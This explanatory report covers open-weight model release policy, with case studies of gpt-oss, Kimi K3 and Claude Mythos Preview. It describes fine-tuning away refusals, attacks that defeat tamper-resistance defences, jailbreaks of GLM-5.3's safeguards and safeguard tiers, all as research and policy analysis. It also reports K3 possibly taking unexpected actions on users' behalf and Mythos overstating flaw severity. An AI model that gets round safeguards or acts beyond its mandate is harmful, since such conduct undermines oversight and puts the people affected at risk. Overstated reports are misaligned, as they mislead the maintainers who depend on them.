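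If each developer measures only the risk its model adds to that of models already available, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three writers, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. By 2026, the models already available included Kimi K3.

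### What happened to the safeguards

Users removed the refusals from gpt-oss after its release, as they had with Meta's Llama models, and hundreds of altered versions appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI had expected this and based its case for publishing on the model's limited abilities, so the loss of the refusals does not refute that case. But only one person needs the skill to remove the safeguards, since everyone else can download the result.

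Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, under its own rules and without external oversight. The use of outside reviewers partly answers this criticism, because they could improve the tests, but they could not stop the release.

### Attempts to make open weights resist fine-tuning

A developer could publish weights more safely if attackers could not easily retrain them, but most attempts to prevent easy retraining have failed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Each model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, was vulnerable to at least one attack.

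New defences also tend to perform worse in independent tests than their inventors claim. Researchers measure a defence by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands. Each step adjusts the model's weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, whereas outside testers found that the best defences withstand several hundred.

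These defences are fragile because they usually suppress knowledge that the model still has. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small AI model then checked part of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training, with no visible damage to unrelated abilities.

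The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing this safeguard would still take less than $100 of computing, if the attacker had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But one group could pay for this and share the retrained model with everyone.

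Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins and that scientists use to predict the effects of mutations. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which harmed predictions about viral proteins more in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with three billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 in computing.

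Filtering gives better results when it is more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, and it did little better than guessing on medical exams. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the model's medical knowledge as to undo a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training.

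Filtering therefore raises the cost of an attack from almost nothing, but only to an amount that a determined group could probably afford. Nobody knows how well these results carry over to frontier models. The models tested had at most 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion in Muse Spark Open. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

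A developer could also combine publication with controlled access. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to trusted users on its own servers.

### Testing a first AGI

OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 and not far ahead of Kimi K2. The first developer of AGI could not make a similar argument. No substitute would be available, so nearly all of the system's risk would be marginal risk from publishing it, and the system would be a large jump from the best existing open model. Under OpenAI's 2025 reasoning, this would count strongly against release. A second developer could argue that its AGI added little risk, but only if someone else had already published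 one.

The developer could still measure some harms against a world without AGI. It could estimate how often people attempt biological attacks, how often they fail for lack of expertise, and what would change if each attacker had an expert adviser. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, using historical frequencies and expert judgement. The paper has no comparable baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because nothing like that has happened without AI.

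A developer testing an AGI would also need to change its assumptions about the adversary. OpenAI assumed that an attacker needed a team of skilled engineers to retrain gpt-oss. A person who downloaded an AGI could ask it to collect the data, write the training code and fix any problems, so money and chips would matter more than skill. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should state an adversary's expertise, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. For an AGI, they would have to describe what that adversary could do with the AGI's help.

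Filtering training data would probably be less effective at preventing misuse of an AGI, since the AGI could read up on whatever its training left out. Even small models can do this to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given passages containing the answers. An additional defence made this harder, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. In cybersecurity, there may be no separate body of knowledge to remove, since much of the skill comes from programming ability and persistence at long tasks, which the developer wants to keep.

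Malicious fine-tuning can still show that a system is too dangerous to publish. If the developer's own team could train the AGI to give competent guidance on biological attacks, others could do the same. If the team failed, that would be much weaker evidence that the system was safe. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's researchers had limited time and used the methods of 2025, whereas anyone who downloads an AGI can keep trying for years, using methods not yet invented. And since an AGI matches human experts in most fields, a low score in biology or computer security would more likely reflect a weak test than a harmless system.

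## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model anyone can download

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. A year later, downloadable models were far stronger. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. At first, people could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and servers. On July 27, the company published the weights, as it had promised, with a 47-page technical report on how it had trained the model and what others would need to run it, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

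The model arrived earlier than most people expected. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to match Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, until early 2027. American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

### Test results and safety evidence

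Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was small on most tests. On the nine coding tests in the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, K3 beat both closed models on two, lost to both on one, and finished between them on six. On GDPval-AA, which tests professional work and uses chess-style ratings, K3 scored 1,686 and Fable 5 scored 1,747. On the usual chess scale, that means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time. K3 was further behind on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where it scored 23.4% and Sol scored 32.3%.

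These scores probably make K3 look somewhat better than it is. One of its two coding wins was on SWE-Marathon, where Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot says this may have lowered Fable's score. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that K3 ran at maximum effort in all its tests and typically used far more text than its rivals to reach an answer.

Neither Moonshot's announcement of K3 nor the model card reports any safety tests, let alone one like OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous. In the announcement, Moonshot does warn that K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction, and advises users to set explicit limits.

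Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before the weights were public and published the results on July 23 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They asked K3 to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, which the best closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

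The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result suggests that K3 could break into a small, badly protected company but is little evidence that it could break into a well-defended one. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

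Without the weights, the institutes could not test K3 after malicious fine-tuning. Their joint assessment covered only hacking, not pandemics, which accounted for nearly all the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 more broadly, including its knowledge of subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, but published the audit on August 10, two weeks after Moonshot lost the ability to withdraw the model.

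### Why Moonshot and the Chinese government want it open

Moonshot says open weights make AI cheaper to use, encourage innovation and give users more control over their data. It also calls a broad, open ecosystem "the best soil" for AGI, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*.

The company also has commercial reasons, and they show in the licence. Anyone may use K3 internally, modify it and share the result without paying, which helps spread the model. But companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million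 of output on Moonshot's own service, so it was not a discount substitute for American models as DeepSeek's R1 had been.

A company that is short of chips also loses less by publishing its weights. Global Times reports that demand for K3 exceeded expectations and that Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions. Moonshot could not have served all those customers anyway, and other companies could now serve them on their own machines. The publicity was useful too. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

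A popular open model brings the Chinese government prestige and influence. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch, and Global Times, a state-run newspaper, contrasts China's openness with America's closed models. Developers abroad who build on Chinese models may come to depend on them, and these models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Open weights also make American limits on chip sales to China less effective, because foreign customers can run a Chinese model on chips that China is not allowed to buy.

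But the government's support has limits. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. The rules could cover a future open-weight model that is good at hacking, depending on how officials define such a tool.

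Most of these motives apply to a company or country that is behind. Customers who wanted the best model would have bought Fable 5 or Sol anyway, so Moonshot gave up little by publishing K3, and the release put pressure on its competitors' prices. A company with the only AGI would give up much more by publishing it, and its government would have military reasons to prevent the release. K3 is therefore weak evidence that anyone would publish the first AGI, but much better evidence that the second or third company to build one might publish it. That would end the first developer's control over who can use AGI, even if that developer had restricted access to its own model.

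### Who can run a model this large

Anyone can download K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Moonshot released the weights in a format called MXFP4, which stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. In this format, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up almost 1.5 terabytes. Many data-centre processors, including the standard version of Nvidia's H100, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 or 19 of them. The model needs more memory for the text it is processing, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run it efficiently.

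K3 needs much less calculation than its size suggests. Its designers divided most of the model into 896 "experts", and only 16 of them work on any one piece of text. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4% of the total. But the next piece of text may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. Memory is therefore the main obstacle to running K3, but a group with enough money can rent it. At $4 an hour for each processor, three ordinary servers with 24 H100s between them would cost about $4,600 for a weekend. Running 64 H100s all year would cost $2.2 million. Newer hardware makes the job simpler. Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible with K3, and eight of those chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the whole model.

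Most users don't need to rent processors, because they can pay a hosting company for each request. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. These hosts have some of the controls that Moonshot gave up. But a customer rejected by one host can try another, perhaps in a country with looser rules, and the hosts don't share a list of banned users.

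Users can also shrink the model. Storing each parameter in 2 bits would reduce the weights to about 0.7 terabytes, small enough for the same pair of Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open, although K3 would run slowly and make more mistakes. Users could instead distil K3 into a much smaller model, which would lose some abilities but could keep the one an attacker needs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. If that continued with AGI, expensive hardware requirements would keep a published system out of most people's homes for about a year, but companies, governments and well-funded criminals could run it within a week.

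### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the frontier lag in 2026 ranged from two to eight months. In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, then found the closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had usually found gaps of six to ten months.

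Epoch AI measured the hacking gap again in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines the results of several tests. The best open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, which, like its predecessor, was made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The gap is smaller on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind by this method. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days.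 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The figures differ partly because they cover different skills and models, but the method matters a great deal even for the same model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on its short hacking tasks, while CAISI tested it on a wider set of subjects and put it about eight months behind. Raschka calculated that K3 was three months behind, but Mowshowitz thought it was at least four and probably six, because he expected it to do worse in practical use than in tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so no fixed set of tests can compare old and new models fairly.

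Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For a first AGI, an estimate of the lag would have to include the time the developer has the system before announcing it, when secrecy may matter most. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability may grow, because Mowshowitz observes that the months are "denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each. If AI research speeds up further, a competitor three months behind could lack advances that once took years to develop.

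A large jump in ability might also take longer to spread. AISI cautioned that its July figures did not show whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that one had. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when customers worry about open ones, but they were comparing GLM-5.3 with their own company's model, and they found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself.

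### Harm since the release

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's November 2026 article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

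The timing is consistent with open weights causing the rise, since K3's weights appeared in late July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. But closed models and the software that lets them act as agents were improving at the same time, and some of the attackers used resold access, which would exist even if nobody published weights. To find out how much open models added, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used in each case and whether they could have done the same with another. No one has published a count of cases that records both.

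K3 is not an obvious choice for a criminal, because it was worse at hacking than the best closed models, GLM-5.3 soon overtook it among open models, and other models cost far less. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network would cost about $85 with the older Claude models it tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try 70 networks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Claude.

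The number of recorded software flaws more than doubled from 2025, to over 100,000 by mid-November 2026, according to Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The article also reports the security firm VulnCheck's finding that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If that share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the new discoveries, many of which came from defenders searching their own code. The figures are therefore consistent with AI helping both attackers and defenders, but they don't distinguish the effects of open models from those of closed ones.

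An experiment by Epoch AI shows more directly what an open model can add. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they publish the new code before most users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving such fixes to GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple tricks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the delay before users get their updates, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, cannot cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded copy.

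Moonshot became more cautious. When it announced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data while keeping general programming skills. The changes modestly reduced the model's score on the company's own hacking test, to 81.0% from 90.5% for a version without them, but K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this rule, the company can publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, even if that model's developer allows only a few trusted organisations to use it. Likewise, if another company built AGI and kept it closely guarded, the rule would still allow Moonshot to publish an equally capable model.

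### The American dispute over restriction

K3 also started a political argument in the United States. On July 24, three days before the weights came out, 25 companies published a letter urging the government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. They argued that open weights support innovation and security research and let organisations run AI on their own machines. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the number of signers doubled within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google. Jensen Huang of Nvidia backed the campaign.

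Many of the supporters had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and several of the others host open models or build products on them. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models, and it had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's answers. Business interests make it harder to explain why Amazon didn't sign, since it released the weights of Ergo on December 1.

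White House officials repeated the accusation about Claude and also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia hardware. Other officials reportedly threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that such moves had no factual or legal basis. None of this affected the release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June, but it had no similar power over a company in Beijing, and after July 27 even Moonshot could not have withdrawn K3.

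American companies kept adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The Republican chairs of two House committees objected in a November 20 report, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and helping American companies build their own open models.

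These proposals address dependence on China, not misuse. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts might keep a hidden weakness out of a government system, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy of K3. Better American open models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but criminals could use them too. The US government can directly restrict only developers under its jurisdiction. To stop a foreign developer from publishing an AGI, it would need an agreement with the other government or some means of coercion.

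## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back from general release

Three months before Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. No law or official order required this. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The model ran on Anthropic's servers or those of its cloud partners. This created a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders use a model before its wider release.

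### What the model could do

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of flaws that Mythos Preview found. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Developers had repaired all of these flaws before the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent programmer Simon Willison traced the OpenBSD repair to March 25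 and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

An attacker who finds a flaw in software still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Mythos Preview was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Anthropic tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives this skill as a main reason for the restricted release. Anthropic attributed the skill to the model's general strength at programming and reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified,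 which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, and that Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

British government testers broadly agreed with Anthropic about the model's abilities. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

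### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic gave two reasons. It had no safeguards strong enough to stop members of the public from using the model for attacks, and it expected other developers to have similar models soon. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many companies would probably have such models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Because others were going to build them, withholding this one could only delay the threat to the world's software, and the delay was valuable only if defenders used it to fix vulnerabilities.

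OpenAI had made a similar decision in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI was guessing about harms that had not yet appeared, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. OpenAI also could not take back the progressively larger models it published, while Anthropic kept the weights and gradually admitted more users, any of whom it could later remove.

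### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own code and open-source code, much of which volunteers maintain.

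Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups to help volunteers deal with the extra work. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

A few partners could protect many people, because a fix to Windows or the Linux kernel reaches everyone who installs the update. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it admitted about 150 more organisations on June 2. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model. Axios' *Anthropic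 and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

### One model, two products

On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. They went offline three days after the launch because of a US government order and returned on July 1.

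Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

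Anthropic's assessment of its safeguards had changed quickly. On June 2, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it said Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and had not found one, though the British institute had made progress towards one in a short test. This was reasonable evidence for a release, but Anthropic was judging the evidence itself and would earn money from the release.

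Splitting a model this way works only under hosted access, since anyone with the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Users also lose more as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, so Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones. A developer that treated AGI this way might have to block much expert work in many fields. The public would then get a much less useful system than the developer's staff and approved partners.

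In August, Anthropic added another way to share the model's hacking skills without giving customers direct access to it. Security companies built Mythos 5 into products that return only a defined result, such as a list of suggested repairs, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Anthropic's own scanning tool for business customers began to work the same way. Customers can use these products to get flaws repaired, but they can't ask the model to attack someone.

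On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the broader Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins, and is open to security teams, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, but individuals cannot apply for it. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems, telecom networks and the like. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this tier. Existing Glasswing members moved into it automatically.

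Anthropic tested the tiers by asking Claude Opus 5.5, another of its models, to carry out ten multi-stage attacks, five times each. Outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model succeeded 34 times, about the same rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). So protection against misuse in the Red Team tier depends almost entirely on vetting users and monitoring what they do. A criminal who took over an approved company's account could use nearly all of the model's capabilities until Anthropic noticed.

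### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than they had before. Anthropic said in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By the end of July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds in their own systems.

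Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by October, compared with about 135,000 flaws found by the partners and by Anthropic's own scans. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been fixed. But one patch can repair several flaws, and the partner figures come from only 33 organisations, which classified their findings in different ways.

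Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to check, because it publishes the results on a public dashboard. By November 2, the scans had found 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including many that nobody had checked first. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of those, or about 12%.

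The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixed flaws. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers that were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported.

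In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts and found that both come from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted the 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed in its public ledger, which lists flaws individually. The dashboard's total of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

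The choice of count affects the trend even more than it affects the total. Using the ledger, VulnCheck says that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November. But in September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) gave the dashboard's total as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so by that count maintainers fixed 208 more. The larger number is probably closer to the truth, since Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in big batches. Still, outsiders cannot use the ledger to check the other 412 fixes.

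Even by Anthropic's figures, reports arrived much faster than fixes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones on May 22. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of this backlog is new. According to the ledger, Anthropic sent more than half of its reports after early September, and security researchers normally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

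The head start ended before most of this work was done. In August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself. That was sooner than the six to 12 months Anthropic had predicted in June. When attackers could first download such a model, maintainers had fixed only about 420 of the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans. The head start was much more useful to companies such as Mozilla, which could repair their own code as soon as Mythos Preview found a problem.

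VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. It tracked 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue and found that attackers had used only two, less than 0.5%, compared with about 1.4% of all recorded flaws. But a successful programme would also produce a low figure, because the aim was to find flaws before attackers did. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many of these flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing.

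### Why fixing lags behind finding

Mythos Preview sped up finding flaws, which is only the first step in fixing them. Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer must understand the report, design a repair that breaks nothing else, and release it. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

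Accurate reports cause this problem too. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that a vast number of programs use to transfer data. He said in the spring that many AI-written reports had become really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. Mythos Preview's reports were less impressive. In May, it produced five "confirmed" findings about curl, but after hours of checking, only one turned out to be a security flaw, of low severity. By November, curl had published 34 later reports from Anthropic. It had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not finished assessing the other nine.

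These results look inconsistent with the 94.2% that outside firms confirmed as real, partly because the firms checked only about a sixth of all findings. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone has already reported it or if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The model exaggerated severity too. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every finding to identify the urgent ones.

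In October, Anthropic responded to its shortage of human checkers by launching a scanner that open-source projects can request. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to see all its findings. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but the checking moves from Anthropic's paid contractors to people who are often volunteers. Later that month, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many, and asked people to post them publicly.

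Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. They didn't have to report the flaws to someone else and wait for fixes, and they paid their own programmers to do the work.

A released patch protects only the people who install it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that hundreds of millions of small devices with built-in software cannot be updated and will stay vulnerable more or less forever. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, as Epoch AI demonstrated when it had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox fixes into working attacks.

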